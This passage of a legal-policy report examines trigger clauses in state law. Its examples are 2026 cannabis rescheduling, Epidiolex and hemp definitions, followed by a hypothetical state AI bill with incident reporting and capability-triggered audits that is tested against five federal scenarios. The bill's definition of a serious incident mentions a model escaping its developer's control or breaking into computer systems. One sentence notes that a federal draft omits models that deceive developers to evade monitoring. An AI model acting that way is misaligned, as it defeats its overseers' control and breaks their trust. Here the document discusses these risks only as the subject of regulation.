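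The statute made this answer likely because it requires a lawyer to certify that something "will not" create significant risk while the conduct is still a federal crime. Few lawyers would sign that. A state that wants a legal opinion to activate an AI law should set a standard that a careful lawyer could meet, such as a finding that federal law probably does not preempt the duties.

### The 2026 rescheduling order

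The federal government began reviewing marijuana's Schedule I status in October 2022, according to Houck (2026). In August 2023, the federal health department recommended moving it to Schedule III, and the Biden administration proposed that change in 2024. JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions* reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) later abandoned the hearing it had announced in August 2024.

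In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) immediately moved marijuana covered by a state medical license to Schedule III, along with federally approved drugs that contain marijuana. It left the question of rescheduling all other marijuana, including recreational marijuana, to a new hearing that began on June 29.

The DEA's final rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), relies on a provision of the Controlled Substances Act that applies when a treaty requires the United States to control a drug. The attorney general may then choose the schedule that best carries out the treaty, without the findings and procedures normally needed for rescheduling. The rule took effect on April 28, the day it was published.

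Opponents asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the rule, but a court let rescheduling go ahead in September (Angell, 2026, *Court allows cannabis rescheduling to proceed*). On October 30 the DEA issued its first registrations, to more than 900 medical dispensaries in seven states. Nearly 7,000 other businesses had applied (Johnson, 2026, *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses*). By November 11 the agency had also rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*).

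The wider rescheduling question was still open in early December, so recreational marijuana remained in Schedule I. The DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists transcripts from eleven days of hearings, and the agency filed its final brief in November (Angell (2026), *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*).

### Did the order activate the trade laws?

A trigger event has probably not occurred, and none of the three states appears to have announced one, though the case that one has occurred is stronger than it first seems.

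The National Craft Cannabis Coalition's *Medical Cannabis in Schedule III* (2026), a memo for small growers, concedes that the order does not mention interstate commerce but argues that any DEA-registered medical business should now be free under the Controlled Substances Act to do business with any other, wherever they are. In *What Schedule III Means for State-Licensed Medical Cannabis Companies*, the lawyers Perez-Bader, Lawrence and Zuber read the rule as not affirmatively authorizing interstate transfers.

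The lawyers' reading fits the state clauses better. Oregon's clause requires a change in federal law "to allow for the interstate transfer" of marijuana, and an order that never mentions such transfers is a weak basis for claiming that change has happened. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Has A List Of Questions For Marijuana Businesses* that the DEA has asked applicants whether they plan to order cannabis from other states. The agency therefore knows that some may try, but a question on a form is not an opinion or memorandum tolerating the trade.

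If a court sided with the growers, a federal change that covered only medical businesses could lead Oregon to permit recreational shipments that remain a federal crime. Oregon's clause activates the whole trade section at once and does not distinguish medical from recreational marijuana. The drafters had imagined that Congress or the Justice Department would open the whole market, not that a treaty-based order would open part of it.

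The Washington Legislature's *House Bill 2504* (2026) would reuse the wording of the 2023 trigger. It would apply testing rules to imported cannabis once "a legal interstate cannabis market" exists, and it defines that market by the same two events. If the bill passed, any doubt about the 2023 trigger would affect both laws.

Federal permission for interstate cannabis trade would not be enough in a state that has no law allowing the trade once the federal government does. Missouri's regulators told businesses in November that interstate trade is not allowed even under federal rescheduling of cannabis, according to Marijuana Moment's *Missouri Officials Warn Marijuana Businesses That Interstate Commerce Is Not Allowed* (2026).

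### Three ways to follow a federal drug schedule

Every state has its own drug schedules and has to decide whether to match changes to the federal ones. Under Ohio's statute, when the US attorney general adds, moves or removes a drug, the same change is "automatically effected" in the state's schedules, although state officials can amend the result later.

Under the Uniform Controlled Substances Act, a model law written for the states in 1970, the state agency adopts the federal change thirty days after the final order appears in the Federal Register, unless it objects within that time. If it objects, the agency delays the change while it publishes its reasons, holds a hearing and announces a decision. Texas has a version of this rule, as did Washington State in the Valium statute that its supreme court refused to enforce.

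The slowest method is a new vote. The legislature lists the drugs itself, and the old listing stays until lawmakers change it.

### Epidiolex: one drug, four routes

Epidiolex is a purified form of cannabidiol (CBD), a compound in cannabis that does not cause a high. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 2018 for two severe forms of childhood epilepsy. CBD from the cannabis plant was then a Schedule I drug, so doctors could not prescribe Epidiolex until the DEA moved it to Schedule V, the least strict schedule, on September 28. The DEA used the same expedited treaty procedure that it later used for medical marijuana in 2026.

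| State | Method | When state law could accommodate the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Automatic adoption | September 28, 2018 |
| Texas | Thirty-day wait, unless the health commissioner objected | Late October 2018 |
| California | Trigger law signed in July 2018 | September 28, 2018 |
| Colorado | New vote in the spring of 2018 | On FDA approval in June, though federal law still blocked sales |

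The manufacturer began selling Epidiolex on November 1, so even the Texas waiting period may not have delayed any patients. Colorado voted in time because the approval was foreseeable while its legislature was in session. A state that needed a vote but whose legislature had already adjourned would have had to call a special session or wait until January.

California's clause is a good model because it covered more than one way the federal government might act. It would apply if CBD itself left Schedule I, or if the FDA approved a CBD product and the DEA put that product in a lower schedule or exempted it. The DEA rescheduled only the approved product, so if the clause had required CBD as a whole to be rescheduled, California doctors would still have lacked clear permission under state law.

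The date Epidiolex left the federal schedules in 2020 was less clear. The DEA told the manufacturer by letter in April that the drug was no longer controlled, but did not publish a rule removing it until August. Under the model act's wording, a letter to a company does not start the thirty-day period. An AI law that follows federal decisions should likewise count from publication, so that a private letter cannot change anyone's duties.

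The Texas health commissioner made rare use of the power to object, opposing the part of the August 2020 rule that excluded hemp from federal drug definitions. The state health department later announced that delta-8 THC, an intoxicating compound made from hemp, was an illegal Schedule I drug. Companies that make it sued, arguing that the commissioner had used an objection to ban products the legislature had legalized in 2019. A judge blocked the department's position in November 2021, and the state appealed.

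A drafter can prevent a dispute like the one over the Texas statute by specifying that an objection only keeps the existing state rule in place. An agency that wants a stricter rule would then have to use its ordinary rulemaking power.

### What rescheduling changed in state law

In a state that uses the model act's wording, the April 2026 order should have changed the state's schedule around May 28, unless the agency objected or the state lists marijuana separately. This makes the scheduling circular, because the federal schedule now depends on whether a state medical license covers the marijuana, and the state's schedule depends on the federal one.

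Readers also disagree about the order's scope. The Maryland Cannabis Administration's *Medical Cannabis Rescheduling Webinar FAQs* state that the change applies only to businesses with a DEA registration. According to the growers' memo, the order moves all state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, and registration is needed only to handle it lawfully. The same uncertainty applies in any state that automatically adopted the federal change.

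In Oklahoma, a change in federal scheduling created new state duties without a vote. On May 8 the state's narcotics bureau wrote to medical cannabis licensees that manufacturers and distributors had to register with the DEA, as companies handling other Schedule III drugs already did. Ganjapreneur's *Oklahoma Requires Medical Cannabis Companies to Register with DEA* (2026) reports that a business that failed to register could lose its state registration. Both that article and MJBizDaily's *Oklahoma cannabis cultivators must obtain DEA registration, state says* report that the bureau promised to take no action before January 1, 2027.

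That duty goes well beyond filing a form. According to the growers' memo, a registered grower has to sell its crop to the DEA at a nominal price and buy it back with a fee added, which is how the order satisfies the treaty. In October the DEA also told businesses seeking registration to start dealing only with companies that had registered or applied in time (Angell (2026), *DEA Warns Medical Marijuana Businesses*). Jackson (2026), *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, gives the deadline as November 29. Oklahoma's legislature voted for none of these requirements, and growers had time to prepare only because the bureau chose to give it to them.

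Elsewhere, the order changed less than its publicity suggested. Castillo (2026) points out in *Medical Marijuana Got Rescheduled. Your Rights Didn’t* that state law still determines whether patients can buy cannabis, grow it or keep it in a nursing home. Huber (2026) reported in *Feds Aren't Answering States' Questions On Marijuana Rescheduling Process* that a South Dakota official told lawmakers in August that "we probably have more questions than answers" about the effect on the state.

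Some states had to do new work to fit the federal categories. Washington's regulators began creating a way for businesses to document that they take part in the medical market (Angell (2026), *Washington Officials Take Steps To Make It Easier For Medical Marijuana Businesses*). Three Republican-led states instead argued in a November court brief that the DEA's restrictions would harm state programs, businesses and patients (Angell (2026), *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*). A state's power to object applies only to its own schedules, so these states could not use it to change the federal conditions.

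### The narrower definition of hemp

Congress removed hemp from the federal definition of marijuana in 2018. It defined hemp as cannabis containing no more than 0.3 percent by dry weight of delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound. The limit did not apply to THCA, an acid in the raw plant that turns into THC when heated, so companies could sell strong cannabis flower as hemp.

In November 2025 Congress changed the limit to 0.3 percent total THC, including THCA. The change takes effect automatically on November 12, 2026. A flower with 0.2 percent delta-9 THC and 15 percent THCA meets the old definition. But the usual conversion counts THCA at 0.877 of its weight, so the flower's total THC is 0.2 + (0.877 × 15), or about 13.4 percent, which is more than 40 times the new limit.

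The act also limits finished products to 0.4 milligrams of total THC per container. Three days before the change was due to take effect, Marijuana Moment reported that the FDA was nine months late with hemp guidance the law required. A state that follows the federal definition can therefore end up with a new limit before the FDA has explained how to apply it.

States define hemp in different ways. Texas copied the 2018 federal wording into its own statute in 2019, so later changes to the federal definition do not change the Texas one. Flower that federal law now treats as marijuana could still be hemp under Texas law, and Texas shops that sell it could face federal enforcement.

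In 2018, Colorado voters replaced the state constitution's definition of industrial hemp with one that gives the term the meaning it has "in federal law or as the term is defined in Colorado statute". This allows the definition to follow changes in federal law, but the word "or" leaves unclear which definition prevails when the two differ.

Wisconsin's 2019 definition of hemp allows 0.3 percent delta-9 THC or a higher federal limit, up to 1 percent. Growers would therefore benefit automatically if the federal limit rose, but a lower one would not bind them without a state vote. The drafters expected Congress to change the limit, but it instead changed what counts toward the existing one.

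Congress gave businesses and states a year's notice, which is much longer than thirty days. The notice was less useful in Texas because the legislature held no regular session between November 2025 and November 2026.

### A period for objection in AI law

Someone drafting an AI law faces the same choice whenever a state accepts compliance with a federal standard. Suppose a state has designated a federal rule that requires incident reports within 72 hours, and the federal agency then extends the deadline to ten days.

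| Method | What happens to the state standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic adoption | It becomes ten days at once | Nobody in the state has examined the change |
| Waiting period with a power to object | It stays at 72 hours while the state agency decides | The agency may miss the change |
| New vote | It stays at 72 hours until the legislature acts | The two rules may differ for years |

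The waiting period is usually the best of these for a federal-equivalence clause. During the wait, developers can comply with both versions by continuing to report within 72 hours. The state agency has time to compare the versions, and the legislature does not have to pass a bill for every technical revision.

Thirty days is probably too short for an AI agency, which might have to compare reporting deadlines, covered companies and audit standards in a long federal rule. A drug agency usually has to decide about only one substance. Ninety days would be more realistic. The agency should also have to announce the start of the period on its website, so that companies and residents can comment before it ends.

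The most important choice is what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the model drug act, the state then adopts the federal change by default. An AI law should follow Wisconsin in treating weaker and stricter federal versions differently. A weaker version should count only if the agency approves it in writing. Otherwise, developers should return to the state's own rule when the period ends. A stricter version could count automatically, since it binds only developers that chose the federal route. In a state whose courts are as strict as Washington's, even a stricter version should wait for a published decision.

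## A worked draft: one state AI bill tested against five events

The bill below is hypothetical, written for a state whose legislature meets every year and passes it in spring 2027. The duty of large developers to report incidents would take effect almost immediately, while a duty to hire auditors would not take effect until AI crossed a capability threshold.

### The invented bill

> Section 1. Definitions.
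> (a) "Large developer" means a company that has trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
> (b) "Serious incident" means an event in which a large developer's model causes death or serious injury, escapes the developer's control, or breaks into a computer system without the owner's permission.
> (c) "Agency" means the state emergency management agency.
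> (d) This act takes effect on July 1, 2027.

The draft bill deliberately defines "incident" broadly. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. A break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, might not be reportable under that law.

> Section 2. Incident reports.
> From October 1, 2027, a large developer that offers a model in this state must report a serious incident to the agency within 72 hours of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if anyone is in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt.

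> Section 3. Preparation.
> (a) By September 30, 2027, after public comment, the agency must publish a dated test protocol that specifies the tasks, the tools a model may use and the number of attempts. It must also name at least two qualified evaluators.
> (b) An evaluator may not accept payment from a large developer.
> (c) By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish a plan for overseeing audits. It must update the plan every two years.

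> Section 4. Audit trigger.
> (a) The trigger event occurs when a model that a large developer offers to the public has a 50 percent time horizon of 160 hours or more under the agency's protocol.
> (b) When a qualified evaluator reports such a result, the agency must publish the report within 5 days and accept evidence from anyone for 30 days.
> (c) Within 60 days of receiving the report, the agency must decide whether the trigger event has more likely than not occurred, and publish its reasons. A finding that it has occurred is a certification.
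> (d) If the agency misses that deadline, the evaluator's report becomes the certification.
> (e) Section 5 becomes operative 120 days after certification. If the agency finds before that day that the result was wrong, it must withdraw the certification. A correction after that day does not end the audits.

Section 4 covers only models on sale to the public, so evaluators need no special access and developers have no testing duty before the trigger event. But a company could use a much stronger model internally for months without setting off the trigger.

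> Section 5. Audits.
> (a) A large developer that offers a model in this state must have an independent audit at least once every 12 months and send the report to the agency within 30 days of receiving it.
> (b) The auditor must check whether the developer has reported every serious incident and whether its safeguards stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks.
> (c) The auditor must have relevant experience and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must provide the records the auditor needs, and the auditor must follow the developer's security rules.

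Paragraph (c) follows the Illinois law, which has similar rules on independence, experience, access and confidentiality, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audit focuses on cyberattacks because time horizons mostly measure software and security work.

> Section 6. Federal equivalence.
> (a) The agency may designate, by regulation, a dated version of a federal statute or final rule whose incident-reporting duty is at least as strict as section 2.
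> (b) A developer that declares it will follow the designated version satisfies section 2 by following it and sending the agency every report it requires. Breach of the designated version is a violation of section 2.
> (c) A designation ends 90 days after the federal version changes or stops applying.

SB 53's clause was the starting point for section 6. The invented version adds New York's copying rule and an automatic end date.

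> Section 7. Yielding to federal law.
> (a) If a federal statute requires independent audits at least as strict as those in section 5, section 5 stops applying to each developer on the day the developer must begin complying with the federal duty.
> (b) The agency must decide within 60 days after the statute becomes law whether paragraph (a) applies. It must compare the companies covered, the frequency and subjects of the audits, and the auditors' independence. Section 5 continues unless the agency certifies that paragraph (a) applies.
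> (c) If a federal statute expressly bars a duty in this act, that duty stops while the bar lasts.
> (d) If the federal duty or bar ends, the state duty resumes 90 days later unless another federal statute bars it. A certification under section 4 stays valid.

> Section 8. Publication, review and enforcement.
> (a) The agency must post each decision under sections 4, 6 and 7 within 3 days, with the evidence, the sections affected and the date of any change.
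> (b) A resident or large developer may challenge a decision or a missed deadline in the state court of appeals within 30 days. The published date stands unless the court orders otherwise.
> (c) Only the attorney general may seek penalties, which may not exceed $1 million per violation.
> (d) No official may promise not to enforce this act unless the legislature approves.

> Section 9. Severability and expiry.
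> (a) If a court strikes down section 4, section 5 stays dormant until the legislature sets a date. If a court strikes down section 7(a), section 5 continues. The other sections stay in force.
> (b) Sections 4 and 5 expire on July 1, 2031, unless a certification under section 4 occurs before then.

### What the bill does in each event

Suppose an evaluator reports a score above 160 hours on November 1, 2027. The agency certifies it on December 31, the last day allowed, and the audit duty begins on April 29, 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would roughly triple during those 180 days, to about 500 hours. That is a large increase to accept for the sake of careful review and fair notice. A legislature that wanted audits sooner would have to set a lower threshold or shorten the 120-day wait.

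The table uses this timetable for every event except the evaluators' disagreement, which puts the certification itself in doubt.

| Event | Incident reports | Audits | Who is most likely to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress bars state laws on model development, March 1, 2028 | Continue for released models, probably stop for unreleased ones | Probably stop before they begin, then resume May 30, 2031 | A developer, in federal court |
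| Congress sets a minimum standard, March 1, 2028 | Continue | Begin April 29, 2028, and end March 1, 2029, if the agency certifies that federal audits are as strict | A resident if the state yields, or a developer if it does not |
| The president issues an order, February 1, 2028 | Continue | Begin April 29, 2028 | The Justice Department or a developer |
| Two evaluators disagree, November 1, 2027 | Continue | Begin April 29, 2028, or stay dormant, depending on the agency | A developer if the agency certifies, or a resident if it does not |
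| Congress repeals its audit law, June 1, 2030 | Continue | Resume August 30, 2030 | A developer |

### Congress bars state laws on model development for three years

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act supplies realistic wording for the first event. LawAI describes the draft as meant to start a conversation rather than become law as written, so the final text could differ. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). "Development" covers anything a developer does or directs before deployment (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

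Under that definition, the federal bar probably applies to only part of section 2. If a released model breaks into a hospital's computers, the state can probably still require a report, because the federal draft doesn't bar state laws on deployed models. If an unreleased model escapes during testing, the bar probably applies, because the incident happens during development. Section 2 covers both kinds of incident in one sentence, and the invented bill's severability clause does not address a ruling that blocks the section for only one of them. California's clause preserves a provision's valid applications when a court rejects others, and the invented bill's clause should do the same.

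The audits are at greater risk. The state would point out that section 5 concerns released models, and the developer would reply that most of its safeguards are built before release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) warns that the line between development and release is hard to draw when a law affects how a company trains or tests a model. The developer would have the stronger argument, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the Illinois audit law among those the draft would federalize.

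Section 7(c) would then stop the audits, but it doesn't require any official to announce that. The attorney general and a developer could disagree about whether the audits were still required and have to settle the question in federal court. A resident who thought the state had given up too easily could not use section 8(b), because there would be no decision to challenge. The agency should have to publish a decision within 30 days, as it does for other changes.

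The Future of Privacy Forum reports that developers would have up to a year after the federal law's enactment to hire a licensed auditor, so there might be no audits under either government's rules until March 2029. DLA Piper reports that the federal audit duty and the bar on state laws would both lapse after three years. That would be March 1, 2031, but section 7(d) delays the state audits until May 30, which leaves a second gap. A state cannot close the first gap, but it can close the second by giving companies their 90 days' notice before the federal law expires, since the date would be known in advance.

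If the federal ban took effect before certification, Sections 4 and 5 would spend three of their four years under it and expire four months after it ended. The bill should postpone their expiry date by the length of any such ban.

### Congress sets a minimum and leaves stronger state laws alone

A federal minimum would do much less damage. If the new statute kept the June draft's safety duties but let states go further, its deadline for reporting most incidents would be 15 days. The agency therefore could not designate it under section 6, and the state's 72-hour rule would continue. The definitions of an incident would also differ. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft does not require actual harm, but omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

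The agency would have until April 30, 2028, to compare the state and federal audits. Federal audits would take place every six months, twice as often as state audits, and would assess a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk. But they might not test the safeguards against ordinary cyberattacks that section 5 covers. Broadband Breakfast raises the same problem with Congress's own proposal, asking who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The invented bill lets the agency decide for the purposes of that bill and lists what to compare, but it has no rule for federal audits that are stricter in one respect and weaker in another. A better clause would end only the parts of the state audit that federal auditors also cover.

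The dates create a worse problem, because the state could spend years preparing for audits and never receive a report. State audits begin on April 29, 2028, and developers have 12 months to complete the first one. If the agency certified the federal audits as equivalent, the state duty would end on March 1, 2029, almost two months before any company had to finish. Making the first audit due within 180 days would move the deadline to October 26, 2028.

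A state's attorney general would also have to opt in to receive incident and audit reports under the federal draft, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The invented bill should require its attorney general to opt in before section 5 yields.

### The president issues an order with no statute behind it

An order telling federal agencies to oppose state audit laws would not trigger any part of section 7, because only a statute can do that. Companies would keep reporting incidents, and audits would begin on schedule. The Justice Department could sue, but the order alone would not give it a winning argument.

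The order could still create conflicts with the bill through federal contracts and grants. Suppose it led a defense agency to prohibit a developer, under its contract, from disclosing security incidents. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract, but the invented bill has no exception, so the developer might have to choose between breaching the contract and paying a state penalty. A narrow exception would let the developer withhold the protected facts if it told the state it was doing so and reported the rest.

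Section 8(d) prevents a governor from agreeing not to enforce the law in exchange for a grant. It could also cost the state money, because if the legislature adjourned in June and a grant agreement was due in September, the governor could not accept a condition against enforcement without calling a special session. That risk is reasonable because it keeps the decision with lawmakers, but they should know about it before they vote.

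### Two evaluators disagree

On November 1, 2027, one evaluator reports that a model has a time horizon of 230 hours, and another reports 100 hours for the same model. A gap this large is realistic because the protocol specifies the tasks but not how long each takes a skilled human, and the evaluators have used different estimates.

Averaging the scores would not settle the matter. The ordinary average is 165 hours, just above the threshold, but the geometric average (the square root of 230 × 100) is about 152 hours, just below it. The geometric average suits a measure that grows by doubling, but a legislature would have trouble explaining to a developer why the choice of average determined whether the company needed an auditor.

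Section 4(c) handles the disagreement adequately if the agency does its job. The agency's staff would examine both sets of human times, decide which was more convincing and publish their reasons by December 31. Anyone who wanted to challenge the decision would normally have until January 30, 2028 to do so.

The draft fails if the agency does nothing. Section 4(d) then makes "the evaluator's report" the certification, but there are two reports with opposite results. Even with only one report, a private organization's score would put state duties into effect without a decision by any state official. This makes section 4(d) the clause most exposed to a nondelegation challenge, a risk the drafter created by accident while trying to stop the agency from delaying.

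The repaired text replaces paragraph (d) and adds a new paragraph. The old paragraph (e) becomes paragraph (f).

> (d) If qualified evaluators report results on opposite sides of the threshold, the agency must order another test within 10 days. It must specify the human completion time for every task in that test. The agency then has 90 days from the first report to decide under paragraph (c).
> (e) If the agency misses its deadline, section 5 stays dormant. A resident or large developer may ask the court to order the agency to decide within 15 days.

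The extra test could delay the audits by 30 days, to May 29, 2028. An evaluation usually takes one or two weeks, so 90 days should be enough if suitable long tasks exist. The repair also gives a reluctant agency more room to delay, since someone has to sue before a court can force a decision. The repair is still safer than automatic certification, which could lead a court to strike down the whole audit program.

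### Congress repeals the law that made the state yield

For the last event, suppose the agency certified the federal audits as equivalent and the state's own audits ended on March 1, 2029. Congress then repeals the federal law on June 1, 2030. Section 7(d) restores the state duty on August 30, and the 2027 certification remains valid, so nobody has to test a model again. Incident reports continue throughout because section 2 never yielded to the federal law.

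A developer might sue, arguing that Congress repealed the law because it opposed mandatory audits. That argument would be weak unless the repealing act also barred state audits. The Supreme Court's 1886 decision on Louisiana's insolvency law supports the state.

The invented bill is less clear about a federal law that a court blocks temporarily. If a judge suspended the federal audits on June 1 and an appeals court restored them on July 15, it would be unclear whether the federal duty had "ended". Restarting the state audits for every short suspension would be wasteful, but waiting for a final judgment could leave companies unaudited for years. The clause could treat a suspension as an end once it has lasted 60 days, and cancel the restart if the federal duty returns before the state audits are due to resume.

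Repeal would also end the federal licenses for auditors. Section 5 does not depend on those licenses, so a developer could keep its auditor if the firm met the state's requirements.

### Three simpler choices

An ordinary law could require audits from January 1, 2028, and add a clause like SB 53's, under which the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. The legislature could instead let an agency require audits by regulation, or wait and pass a bill after AI crosses the threshold.

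The cost estimates in the table assume that the agency needs eight staff at $200,000 each, or $1.6 million a year, and exclude the cost of evaluations.

| | Speed | Legal risk | State cost before the event | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented bill | Audit duty begins about six months after a qualifying score | Nondelegation, plus preemption once duties begin | $1.6 million a year | Lawmakers choose the duties and an agency decides the timing |
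| Ordinary law with a savings clause | Audit duty already in force | Preemption, with lawsuits likely soon | $1.6 million a year | Lawmakers choose both |
| Agency rulemaking power | Depends on when the agency starts and finishes a rule | Nondelegation if the standards are vague, plus preemption | $1.6 million a year if the agency hires in advance | Mainly the agency |
| Waiting to legislate | One legislative session or more | None for now | Almost nothing | Lawmakers, with fuller evidence |

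An ordinary law is the fastest option and makes it clearest to voters who imposed the audits. But companies would have to pay for audits even if AI progress stalled well short of the threshold. The savings clause adds little legal protection.

If the trigger event never occurred, the invented bill would cost the state $6.4 million in staff by July 2031. That estimate may be too low. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the federal center that tests AI models has a $15 million appropriation, and the June draft would authorize $100 million a year. New York spares taxpayers some of the expense by charging large developers for oversight, MultiState reports. Adding such a fee to the invented bill before the trigger event would also give developers an immediate reason to sue, and probably the right to do so.

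Rulemaking power is the most flexible choice because an agency could change the test when newer models made it outdated, whereas changing the number 160 in section 4 would require another legislative vote. But a legislator could support the law without ever voting for audits, and a new governor's appointee could decline to require them. Clear deadlines would reduce that risk and make the law more like the invented bill.

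Legislators who wait to regulate can commission a study in the meantime. Virginia's SB 384 directs state officials to study independent AI auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier versions of the bill would have created a system for licensing them. A study gives lawmakers better evidence and can shorten drafting, but it cannot put an audit duty into force while the legislature is out of session.

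### A checklist for judging a trigger bill

- Can anyone confirm the trigger event from a public record? If not, does the bill name an official, an evidence standard and a deadline?
- What happens if that official does nothing, or if two qualified experts disagree?
- Does the legislature write every duty in full and use dated versions of outside tests and federal rules?
- On a calendar, is the state ready before duties begin, and must companies finish a first report or audit before the law could yield?
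- If Congress bars one duty, or one application of it, do the others continue?
- Does the state yield only to binding federal law, and only once companies must comply with it?
- If that federal law expires, or a court blocks it, when does the state duty return?
- Who can challenge a decision or a missed deadline, in which court, and does the starting date hold in the meantime?
- If a court strikes down the trigger, do the duties begin, continue or stay dormant?
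- When does the dormant part expire, and does a federal ban stop the clock?
- How much will the state spend each year if the event never occurs, and could a federal grant condition make that cost larger?
- Would an ordinary law with a fixed date do the same work with fewer ways to fail?
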